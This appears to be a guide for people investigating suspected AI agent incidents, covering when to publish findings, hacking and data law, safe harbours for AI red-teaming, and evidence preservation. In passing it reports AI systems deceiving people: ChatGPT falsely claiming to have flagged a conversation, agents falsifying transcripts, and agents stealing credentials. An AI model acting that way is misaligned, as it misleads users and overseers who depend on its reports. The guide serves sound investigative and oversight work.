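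People can escape this loop if each acts on a favourable impression only some of the time, which for a group of 15 means about 15% of the time. The group would then take a harmful step about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own impression, and would miss a good one about 18% of the time. A majority vote of the same 15 people would go wrong less than 2% of the time. So rational people can avoid most of the curse without communicating, but they still do far worse than people who vote.

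Probably few people reason this carefully. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports the results of a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which people bid for an object whose value only the seller knew. A bidder who fully corrected for the winner's curse would have bid about 3.00, and one who ignored it completely would have bid 3.56. The average bid was 3.78. In a version with no curse, people bid 2.03 when the correct bid was about 2.00, so they could judge a price well enough when they did not have to think about why the seller might accept it.

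Experienced firms seem to do better. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by companies in federal auctions. But those companies bid repeatedly and had a lot of money at stake. Most people who come across a suspected AI incident have never seen one before, so they are probably more like the people in the experiment.

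The third remedy is to defer to the group on what to do while keeping one's own opinion. In a deliberately silly example from Bostrom and colleagues, only the tallest person may act. With five people, this rule would cut the chance of a harmful step from 58% to 16%, the chance that any one person would take it. Better rules are to follow existing laws and customs that prevent lone action, or to hold a majority vote and accept the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. That worked in a field whose members could reach one another. National laws help less when the people able to act live in different countries, because the outcome for everyone may depend on the most permissive country's laws.

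If a vote is impossible, a person can imagine how it would go. Someone who knows that most informed people would oppose publishing should not publish, even if they disagree. This will not work perfectly, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, but it should still restrain those who realise they are unusually optimistic.

It also matters who gets a vote. Four people who have spent weeks searching for rogue agents are not a fair sample of those who might have searched, because others may have decided at the outset that it was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone the step would affect, but outsiders don't know the secret in question. In a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas suggest imagining that the outsiders did know the secret, and asking whether they would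 want it released in the real world, where most people don't know it.

### Whether acting alone is mostly good

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought society already deals with the problem in many areas. He gave the example of a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, a market economy benefits from entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas will fail.

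Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for small risks of extreme harm, under-regulated areas and new technologies. He thought future AI belonged in all three categories. A decade later, this seems largely right about AI incidents, where the laws cover few events and officials may take weeks to respond. An outsider who wrongly publishes dangerous details can't count on anyone to catch the mistake later. But a few hundred stray posts on a gardening club's website carry no obvious risk of disaster, so a person who finds them has little need for elaborate corrections for the curse.

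Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, objected to the principle more strongly. He noted that Bostrom and colleagues concede it might not have done any good historically, and he listed people who did a great deal of good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. He also argued that many things already hold people back, such as loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would add another. He thought that anyone who wants to stop a particular action should explain what harm it would do.

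Bostrom and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They suggested that people may remember lone action's successes better than its failures. They also argued that the curse could be real and still have done good on balance, by offsetting an even stronger tendency to obey. In their 2013 version, they acknowledged more frankly that if two biases have been cancelling each other out, removing one could make matters worse. They compared this to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other.

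One reader of *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* thought that acting alone may be good until it suddenly isn't, because some modern technologies could do permanent global damage. Another answered that people in every age could have said this about their own time. A third noted that the curse depends on everyone wanting the same thing. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Many of the people who could have leaked them but didn't had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was weak evidence that leaking was wrong.

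Some of Hornbein's examples are weaker for the same reason. Tubman and Schindler opposed people whose aims they rejected, so their disagreement did not come from an honest error of estimation. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands, could have ended the practice if it had not worked. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false, made it less likely that someone else would take an irreversible step. None of them resembles a researcher about to release something dangerous that other well-meaning researchers have chosen to hold back.

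But Hornbein seems right that people can misuse the principle. A company could tell an employee that none of their colleagues wants to speak out, when most of them are afraid of losing their jobs. How far someone should correct for the curse probably depends on what is already holding them back. An employee who could lose a career is already strongly deterred and may need to correct only a little, while an outsider who can quickly post a discovery and get a lot of attention for it has little to deter them and should correct much more.

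Another of those readers summed up a sensible compromise as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People who form their own views before hearing everyone else's give the group better information to decide with, and they can do this while still following the principle of conformity.

### Shared errors, unequal expertise and private motives

The worked example assumes that everyone's errors are independent and equally large, but neither is likely in a real incident. Researchers read the same news stories and often ask the same AI models whether a trace looks suspicious, so many of them will make the same mistake.

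Shared errors weaken the curse, because five people who think alike decide more like one person. If the five researchers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one would publish wrongly would fall from 58% to about 41%. But the remedies would also work less well. The chance that a majority would wrongly approve would rise from 3% to about 11%. A researcher who consults four friends with the same background and the same favourite AI model therefore gains much less than they might think, and would do better to ask one person who is likely to see it differently.

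Differences in expertise matter because inexperienced people make larger errors, and the largest errors are the ones that lead to harmful action. Suppose that four of the five are experts whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the fifth is a novice with a standard deviation of 2. The four experts alone would wrongly publish about 9% of the time, and adding the novice raises this to 37%. The best response is for the novice to leave the decision to the experts, but novices often don't realize that they lack expertise.

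Private motives are harder to correct, because people rarely admit to them. If each of the five researchers unconsciously adds half a unit to their estimate because publishing would help their career, the chance that at least one of them publishes wrongly rises from 58% to 84%. A vote would not remove this bias, since they all share it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that biologists face much the same pressure, because choosing not to publish a paper seldom helps a scientist get tenure. A simple test is to ask whether one would still want the step taken if somebody else got all the credit.

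Developers often have the opposite motive, because an incident is embarrassing and may lead to a lawsuit. When a company argues for silence, outsiders should judge its reasons and give little weight to its disagreement alone. They should still give it some weight, because the company may know of a danger that they can't see.

### Applying the model to looking, reporting, intervening and publishing

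The unilateralist's curse matters little for passive investigation. If nineteen people decide that an old public wiki is not worth reading and a twentieth reads it anyway, the twentieth usually loses only an afternoon if the others were right. But in an active investigation, one person's probe can spoil the evidence for everyone. An agent that receives an unexpected message may change its behaviour, and nobody can then find out what it would have done otherwise. Anyone considering sending such a message should first try to find out who else is watching the agent.

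Private reports also need little extra caution, because they go to someone who can check them and a second email can usually correct an honest mistake. The greater danger is that everybody assumes somebody else has reported, as in the bystander experiments. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote that maybe a third of its valid security bugs are reported more than once. Duplicate reports take up developers' time, but never hearing of the bug would be much worse. A report that names an individual to the police deserves more care, since the police could search that person's home before anyone has tested the accusation.

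The risk from an intervention depends on whose system it affects. When a company blocks an intruder on its own network, nobody else is entitled to make that decision, so there is no group whose most optimistic member decides for the rest. Deleting posts from a shared website is riskier. If any of five moderators can delete a page, the one most inclined to see spam decides for all five, and the others may never learn what the page contained. On the German wiki, some of the deleted pages are permanently lost. Saving a copy first takes almost no effort and makes most deletions reversible, which removes much of the problem.

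The curse applies fully to publishing, because one person can publish alone and nobody can undo it. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the *Progressive* magazine worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, when probably only four governments knew it and each had chosen to keep it secret. They leave open whether the magazine was wrong. If six groups find a web page with a working access key on it, and five keep quiet until the owner has replaced the key, the sixth can still expose the key by publishing a list of addresses that includes the page.

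AI models have probably increased the number of people who can publish a given software flaw. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes a case from May in which Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. He told a closed list of security engineers and posted a fix in public without explaining why it mattered. Somebody else noticed the fix, understood it and announced the flaw publicly. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, had independently reported the same flaw only nine hours after Kim. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, has also seen several groups using AI models report the same flaw while it was still supposed to be secret.

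When more people find the same secret, each of them should be more cautious about publishing it, because it is more likely that at least one will misjudge. But a secret that several people have found in a day will probably not last long, so keeping it does less good and publishing it does less additional harm. This second effect may well outweigh the first for a flaw that anyone with a common AI model could find, but probably not for a detail that took inside access or months of work to discover.

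People who withhold a finding seldom say they have done so, so someone who finds the same thing can easily believe they are the only one. Lewis and colleagues describe the debate after a worrying 2001 paper about a modified mouse virus, when stories circulated that other researchers had got similar unexpected results and quietly thrown out their stocks. A person who finds no public mention of an incident should therefore not conclude that nobody else knows about it.

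Holding back can be a mistake too. In 2013, researchers who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. This limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings on both how new the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Having more laboratories check the findings privately would have exposed the disagreement sooner without making the sequence public.

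A finder who is tempted to publish can often learn roughly how many other finders there are by asking whoever receives the reports. A developer may refuse to name them, but it can usually say whether there are any and whether they have agreed to wait.

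## Legal limits on looking into other people's systems

Reading public pages is usually lawful, but the legal risk rises sharply once a finder gets past a login. The table ranks common investigative acts roughly from least to most risky for someone in the United States or Britain acting without permission.

| Act | Risk of a hacking charge | Other legal risks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | Very low | Few |
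| Asking a public AI model ordinary questions | Very low | Few, within its terms of use |
| Downloading public pages in bulk | Low, unless the owner objects or the site breaks down | Breach of contract, copyright, data protection |
| Opening an account under a false name | Low by itself in the US; less clear in Britain | Breach of contract; fraud, if the aim is to get something of value |
| Breaking an AI model's terms, such as by testing its safeguards | Low in the US; less clear in Britain | A lost account, a lawsuit, or output that is illegal to create |
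| Testing a password or key found in public | High | A lawsuit by the owner |
| Entering an attacker's server | High | A lawsuit by its real owner, who may be another victim |

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which in practice covers almost any computer connected to the internet. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope Of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021). Prosecutors can bring charges, and victims can sue, though they must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of working out what the intruder did counts towards that amount. A researcher who opens one file on a small company's server could easily cause a loss of that size,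 because the company would have to investigate whether the researcher had opened anything else.

Courts disagreed for years about what it meant to exceed authorised access under the CFAA. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the CFAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that someone who may obtain information for some purposes does not violate the law by obtaining it for others. Justice Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a given part of a system (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*).

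This helps someone who uses a public website in a way its owner dislikes. But if a bad motive doesn't make permitted access a crime, unauthorized access is presumably still a crime when the motive is good. Van Buren also had a login, which most outside investigators don't have.

Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the Court did not say exactly what counts as a gate. A password clearly does, but a sentence in the terms of use may or may not. In 2022, a federal appeals court in California held that the company hiQ Labs had probably not violated the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles in bulk, since anyone could open those pages. But hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's claim for breach of contract, partly because people working for it had used fake accounts, and it accepted a judgment of $500,000. Copying public pages in bulk is therefore unlikely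 to lead to a hacking conviction, but it can still be expensive. If another group has already released a copy of the pages, as Von Arx's group did with the German wiki, using that copy avoids most of the problem.

### What the Justice Department's policy protects

In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. The instructions, in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors, define such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

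The policy also rules out charges that rest only on a breach of a public website's terms. When it announced the change, the Department of Justice gave the examples of using pseudonyms on a social network that bans them and creating fictional accounts on hiring or rental websites. An investigator who opens an account under a false name to read a forum is probably safe from federal charges, but the forum may still close the account.

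Someone tracing an AI agent gets less protection than the phrase "good-faith research" suggests. Suppose a researcher finds a server's address and password in an agent's public posts, and logs in to learn which company was running the agent. The researcher means well but wants to identify an operator rather than find a flaw in the server, and the results may do nothing to make similar servers safer. A sympathetic prosecutor might decline the case anyway, but it would be unwise to rely on that, especially as the policy explicitly allows prosecutors to charge people for entering someone else's account.

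The fact that the password was in plain view does little to excuse using it. The policy says that technology "all too often" permits illegal access, and that a barrier can show an owner's wishes even if it fails to keep people out. The researcher's knowledge matters more, because prosecutors must prove that the person was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Someone who follows a search result to a page that should have been private is therefore in a much better position than someone who types in another person's password. Once a person has received and understood an unambiguous written demand to stop, the department treats any further access as unauthorised.

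Nobody can enforce the policy in court. It guides only federal prosecutors, so a state can still bring charges under its own computer-crime law, and the system's owner can still sue.

### Britain and Belgium

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter than the CFAA. Anyone who uses a computer to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised, commits a crime even if they do no damage. The maximum sentence for the basic offence is two years in prison. The Act has no defence for research or the public interest. It also covers more misuse of valid logins, and British courts have convicted police officers who looked up records for private reasons, much as Van Buren did.

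The government has promised to change the Act, but apparently not by much. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May 2026, citing people briefed on the plans, that the new defence would cover only scanning of systems that face the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a weakness, so they could not confirm it was real. They would need to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people hold. They would also have to do the tests themselves, and the plans did not address whether that rules out using an AI agent.

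Entering an attacker's server to study a campaign would remain a crime. One researcher told The Record that a senior police officer had advised them not to worry about having done this, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Prosecutors may well do so, but one officer's informal remark does not bind them.

Members of the House of Lords have since pressed for reform during a debate on another bill. The government still expected to make the change in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. Researchers in Britain should assume they have no such defence until a new one is in force.

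Since 2023, Belgian law has given a legal defence to anyone, including hobbyists, who looks for weaknesses in a system without the owner's prior consent. Belgium rewrote the rules in 2024. Researchers must have no intent to cause harm and must do no more than is necessary to confirm the weakness. They must send a short report to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding it, and a full report within 72 hours. They also need the centre's agreement before publishing. Because the defence covers finding weaknesses, it would be a poor fit for someone who enters a server to identify the AI agent using it. It also offers no protection from another country's law if the server is located there.

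### Why a security safe harbour may not cover an AI model's behaviour

Many companies publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who keep to stated conditions. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bug-reporting rules. But most of these promises were written with conventional security flaws in mind. IBM (2025), for instance, protects testing or investigation of "a security flaw or vulnerability".

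An AI model can behave badly without having a security flaw, as when an agent lies about its work or ignores an instruction to stop. To reproduce the behaviour, a researcher may have to use prompts that the model's terms forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that safe harbours covered problems such as unauthorised access to accounts, while the terms of use banned getting round a model's safeguards. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation.

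The paper proposed that developers make two promises. In a legal safe harbour, a developer would agree not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would no longer be the sole judge of their good faith. In a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. The second promise matters because a suspension can end a project without a lawsuit. It is difficult to tell researchers from people who falsely claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet applicants in advance, or that an independent body could review suspensions afterwards.

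A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't exempt anyone from criminal law. In some countries, knowingly asking a model for certain images is a crime whatever the reason, so the paper asked governments to provide protection as well.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In 2025, Longpre and many of the same researchers broadened the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes covering all kinds of AI flaws, and a way of passing reports to every affected company. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how reports might reach those companies. A coordination centre would tag each report, and Meta, for example, could subscribe to those about its Llama models.

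Part of this now exists. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug-reporting programmes for others, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations it follows. An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" as authorised, to waive conflicting terms of use to a limited extent, and not to sue or report the researcher. The quoted wording clearly covers a model's behaviour, but the statement has no equivalent of the 2024 proposal for restoring suspended accounts.

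HackerOne turns on its conventional safe harbour by default for new programmes, but customers have to opt in to its AI safe harbour. A researcher should therefore check a company's page for the AI badge before testing. Developers' own rules can be narrower. In January, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that Anthropic allowed researchers to take only the minimum steps needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and asked them to coordinate with the company on when to publish. OpenAI selected outside testers through an application process. CyberScoop also quoted HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

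Even the broadest of these promises would give little protection to someone following agents across the web. HackerOne warns that a company adopting the statement can't authorise research on anyone else's systems. If OpenAI had adopted it, the statement would have protected a person who tested OpenAI's model, but not if they then logged in to the German wiki as a moderator to see what the model had done there.

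### Personal data, defamation and stolen files

Even an investigator who never tries to log in to someone else's system can get into legal trouble over what they collect and publish. In the EU and Britain, usernames and internet addresses are often personal data, even on a public page. People who keep such records for purely private purposes are generally exempt from data-protection law. Organisations and people who make the records public are not exempt, so they need a lawful reason to hold the data and should keep no more than they need. The exemptions for journalism and research vary by country. Uploading a visitor log to a commercial AI model for analysis also shares the data with another company.

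Under the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, a researcher who comes across other people's data must stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. This makes sense for a vulnerability, where the owner still has the original, but is harder to apply to a suspected incident, where the exposed file may be the best evidence and an AI agent may be about to change it. The researcher should ask the owner or a lawyer before deleting or sharing the file, and meanwhile store it securely without reading it.

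Investigators risk a defamation claim whenever they say who was responsible. In American cases about matters of public concern, the person suing generally has to prove that the accusation was false. In England, a company must first show serious financial loss, but the publisher then usually has to prove either that the accusation is true or that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Accusing OpenAI based only on the agents' names would therefore have been especially risky in England. It is safer to describe the evidence, such as addresses related to a company appearing in a visitor log, and to give other possible explanations. Careful wording won't always help, because a court will consider what ordinary readers would take it to mean.

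Agents sometimes leave stolen material on outside services, as the Hugging Face attackers did with credentials. US federal offences involving stolen passwords mostly require intent to defraud, which an honest researcher doesn't have. British law is stricter about personal data, which the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or keep without the consent of whoever controls it. Preventing crime and acting in the public interest are defences, but the accused has to prove them.

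Publishers have somewhat more freedom in the US. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public issue, because he had played no part in recording it. The ruling does not protect someone who breaks into a system. For an outsider who finds a file of passwords, it is usually enough to note its address and the time and tell the owners.

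### An owner's freedom and an outsider's

In July, Hugging Face could read its own logs, test its own security and copy its own disks. The same actions might have been crimes if an outsider had taken them. Owners face some limits too. A company may have promised its customers not to read their private files, laws on workplace monitoring may protect its staff, and its cloud provider may restrict certain tests. A developer faces fewer limits when reading transcripts of its own tests than when reading customers' conversations.

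Outside its own network, Hugging Face was in much the same legal position as any other outsider. Even a working password for the OpenAI server named in its records would not have given it the right to log in. Entering someone else's system to retaliate or to stop an attack raises the separate problems of intervening in an emergency.

An outsider can gain much of an owner's freedom to investigate by asking the owner for permission. The gardening club in the earlier example could give a researcher its visitor log, or a temporary account for looking at deleted pages. The owner should give permission in writing and specify which systems it covers, when it ends, and what the researcher may copy. The permission also has to come from someone entitled to give it, so the club can't authorise tests on its hosting company's machines, which may hold hundreds of other people's websites.

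### When to stop and ask

For most outsiders, a short email to the owner will settle more than a legal opinion would. Some steps are risky enough that an investigator should stop until they have permission or advice:

- Using a password, key or private link meant for someone else, even just to see whether it works. The owner can check that safely.
- Continuing after the owner, the developer or a hosting company has told them to stop.
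- Opening or copying files that turn out to contain private messages, health records, passwords or a company's secrets. Material that may show child abuse should go straight to the police or a specialist hotline, with no copy taken.
- Trying to get past an AI model's safeguards, unless a written policy covers that model and that kind of test.
- Sending an AI agent to investigate. It may log in somewhere or message another agent without asking, and the person who started it may have to answer for that.
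- Following a trail to a server in another country, where a defence available at home may not apply.
- Publicly naming a person or company as responsible.

Permission from the owner can solve the first of these problems, but the investigator needs a lawyer for data-protection or defamation problems. In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, helps security researchers with legal questions. Calling them is much more useful before logging in to a system than afterwards.

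## Checking a suspicion and preserving the evidence

An investigator can do most of the checking without touching anyone else's system. The order of the steps matters. The investigator should write down what happened and when, save the originals, record their hashes, list the rival explanations, look for independent traces, and then ask someone else to repeat the check. Saving comes early because pages change. A moderator at the gardening club could mistake the agents' posts for spam and delete them all in an afternoon, while finding out who wrote them can usually wait a week.

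### Notes, originals and hashes

The first note should separate what the researcher saw, such as "312 new posts on the roses page between 02:10 and 05:40 UTC", from what they concluded, such as "AI agents have taken over the site". The observation stays useful even if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. The note should also list the searches that found nothing.

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is probably the best public guide to saving online evidence. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it for people investigating war crimes and human rights abuses. For a web page that may end up in court, the guide recommends saving at least the URL, the source code and a capture of the full page with the date and time. The source code can contain hidden text that a screenshot leaves out. The guide also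 recommends saving any images or video separately and recording the name and IP address of the person who saved the page.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a different code, so if the code still matches a year later, nobody has altered the file. Windows, macOS and Linux can all compute one with a built-in command. SHA-256 is a sensible type to use, since researchers showed in 2017 how to make two different files with the same code under the older SHA-1. The hash should come from the saved file, because a rotating advertisement on the live page may change the code at every visit.

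A researcher who holds the only copy of a hash could still alter the file and compute a new one. Emailing the hash to a colleague or lawyer the same day largely solves this problem. It also keeps the evidence private, because in practice nobody can reconstruct a saved page from its hash.

A chain of custody is a dated record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence and what each of them did with it. A plain text file is enough for most private researchers. In it, a researcher might write that they saved the page at 14:05 UTC on October 3, copied it to a second drive that evening, and sent a copy to a named person at the hosting company two days later. OHCHR recommends leaving one copy untouched and doing all analysis on another, because even converting a file to a new format changes it. It also repeats the common backup rule of keeping three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy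 in a different place. A gap in the chain gives a company's lawyers an easy way to question the evidence, though it won't always make the evidence useless.

### Rival explanations

People who find something strange tend to look for more evidence of whatever they first suspected. Writing down other possible explanations early makes it easier to choose checks that could prove the suspicion wrong.

| Explanation | What tends to point to it | A useful check |
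|---|---|---|
| A human prank | The only evidence is a screenshot, or an account that gains attention from the story | Find the original page and learn who could post on it |
| Ordinary spam | Links or product names, with the same text on unrelated sites | Search for a distinctive phrase and see what the posts promote |
| An agent following a person's instructions | Irregular timing, or content that suits the owner's interests | Compare the timing with the agent's schedule and ask its owner |
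| A chatbot's invented story | Every detail comes from one conversation | Look for a fact outside the conversation that would exist only if the story were true |
| A real incident | Traces in records that the suspected source does not control | Ask the affected party to search its own logs |

The explanations can overlap. An agent that steals passwords because its owner told it to has still caused a real incident, but it would be wrong to say it had escaped control.

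In January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents only, and within days its agents seemed to be founding a religion and declaring war on humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of this behavior humans had prompted. Agents normally woke every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Intervals of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 hours give a score of about 0.02, while intervals of 0.2, 0.5 and 11.3 hours give a score above 1.

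Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. Li took the low scores as a sign of autonomy and the high scores as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six widely shared themes to the accounts that first posted them. None of those accounts had clearly regular timing, although two could not be classified by timing.

There is reason for some caution about these percentages. Li's main test of the method was a 44-hour shutdown of the forum, but the paper contradicts itself about which agents came back first afterwards, the ones people were operating or the scheduled ones. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li attributes the drop to people no longer prompting such posts, but it would look much the same if the posts were a joke that had gone stale.

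The simplest evidence was probably the best. Li cites security researchers who found that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated the forum's 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that a fault let people post as any agent, so an agent's name on a post proved very little about who wrote it. Fortune (2026) reported that the talk of human extinction appeared to be largely fake, but that the exposed passwords and the malware on the platform were real. Someone who checked only the extinction talk would have missed those dangers.

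A chatbot's invented story can be especially convincing because the chatbot will keep answering questions about it. Fortune (2025) described the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner who spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Asking the same chatbot to confirm its story therefore doesn't verify it. A different chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks give up the belief. Evidence from outside any chatbot would be better still, such as a reply from OpenAI about whether it had received the flags.

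### The PromptLock false alarm

In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. (Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment.) The files did use an AI model to write attack code as they ran, but they came from a research project at New York University. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work.

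iTnews reported that ESET had taken the files for working ransomware made by criminals. That seems a little harsh, since ESET's announcement says that it had seen no actual attacks and that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. But ESET did not know whose work it was. It learned this two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, and its published correction is dated September 3.

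Reading the code more closely might not have helped, because ESET was right about what the program did and only lacked knowledge of where it came from. It was more useful to ask whether anyone had been attacked and who had uploaded the files. ESET listed seven files, some for Linux and some for Windows, but they all came from one laboratory and so count as a single sighting. News stories that repeated the announcement added no evidence. A list of rival explanations should therefore include research and authorised tests, and privately asking other security firms or university groups may be the quickest way to check for them. ESET published a hash for each file, so anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the same file.

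A false alarm is also weak evidence about the next case. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* describes Google's later discovery that attackers were using malware that did rely on language models.

### What a positive check is worth

Suppose people check 1,000 suspicions, of which 2% are real. The check catches 90% of the real incidents and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 18 of the 20 real incidents, but also 98 of the 980 false suspicions. Only 18 of the 116 flagged cases, or about 16%, are real, even though the check gives the right answer 90% of the time.

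| Stage | Real | Not real | Chance that a case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged by one check | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Flagged again by an independent check | About 16 | About 10 | 62% |
| Flagged again by a dependent check | About 17 | About 78 | 18% |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds of a real incident start at 1 to 49. A flag is nine times as likely when the incident is real as when it isn't (90% against 10%), so one flag raises the odds to 9 to 49, and an independent second flag raises them to 81 to 49, or 62%. A third would raise the chance to about 94%.

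This works only if the second check isn't prone to the same mistakes as the first. Suppose instead that a friend reads the same screenshots and asks the same AI model about them. Of the cases the first person flagged, the friend might flag 95% of the real ones but also 80% of the false alarms, because what fools one of them usually fools the other. The second flag then raises the chance that the case is real only from 16% to 18%, although two people agreeing feels much more convincing.

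An investigator who requires flags from two independent checks will miss about 4 of the 20 real incidents, compared with only 2 using one check. It makes sense to require both flags before accusing a company, but not before warning someone who may be losing data.

The 2% is only an illustration. Nobody has a good estimate of the true figure, which must vary a great deal. If a fifth of suspicions were real, a single flag would raise the chance to 69%. An odd post that matches the known habits of the agents on the German wiki is much more likely to be real, before any check, than a stranger's claim that their chatbot has become conscious.

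### Independent traces and a second checker

Two traces are independent when the same mistake or liar is unlikely to have produced both. Two pages on the gardening club's site do little to corroborate each other if one account could have written both. The hosting company's traffic log is better evidence, and so is a copy that a web archive made before the researcher arrived.

The person who repeats the check should start from the saved files, without seeing the researcher's conclusion. The researcher should ask "What do you think produced these posts?" rather than "Do you agree that these are OpenAI's agents?" Mixing in ordinary posts from the same site also helps. If the second person can't tell the suspicious posts from the ordinary ones, the researcher is probably seeing a pattern that isn't there.

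### Records that an agent could have altered

A hash can't reveal changes an agent made before the hash was taken. For every log, the investigator should ask who was able to write to it at the time. An agent with control of a machine can often change the logs stored there, so those logs are closer to the agent's own account than to a neutral record. A log on a separate machine is much stronger evidence if it accepts new entries but allows no edits. A bill or traffic record from a company whose systems the agent never entered is stronger still.

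The practical test is to pick random events from the outside record and look for them in the agent's, then do the reverse. Even a developer's transcripts need this check, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of theirs. But a mismatch doesn't prove concealment. Most of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined were missing a small part of the agent's activity, apparently in part because the agents' working environments had been reset. The researchers also had no timestamps for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the times.

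If no outside record exists, the investigator should say so and describe the entry as what the log shows, not as what happened.

### Checking an AI model's analysis

Many logs are too long for a person to read, and even the METR and Redwood reviewers relied on an AI model and sometimes missed its errors. An investigator who does the same should use an ordinary program for any counting and have the model quote the exact line that supports each claim. Searching the original log for that line quickly shows whether the model invented it.

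Such a search can't reveal what the model overlooked, so someone has to read a random sample of the entries it marked as harmless. If all the entries in a sample of 100 are harmless, the model has probably mislabelled fewer than 3% of the entries it marked that way, because with an error rate of 3%, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. Another good test is to plant 20 known examples in a working copy before the analysis starts and see how many the model finds.

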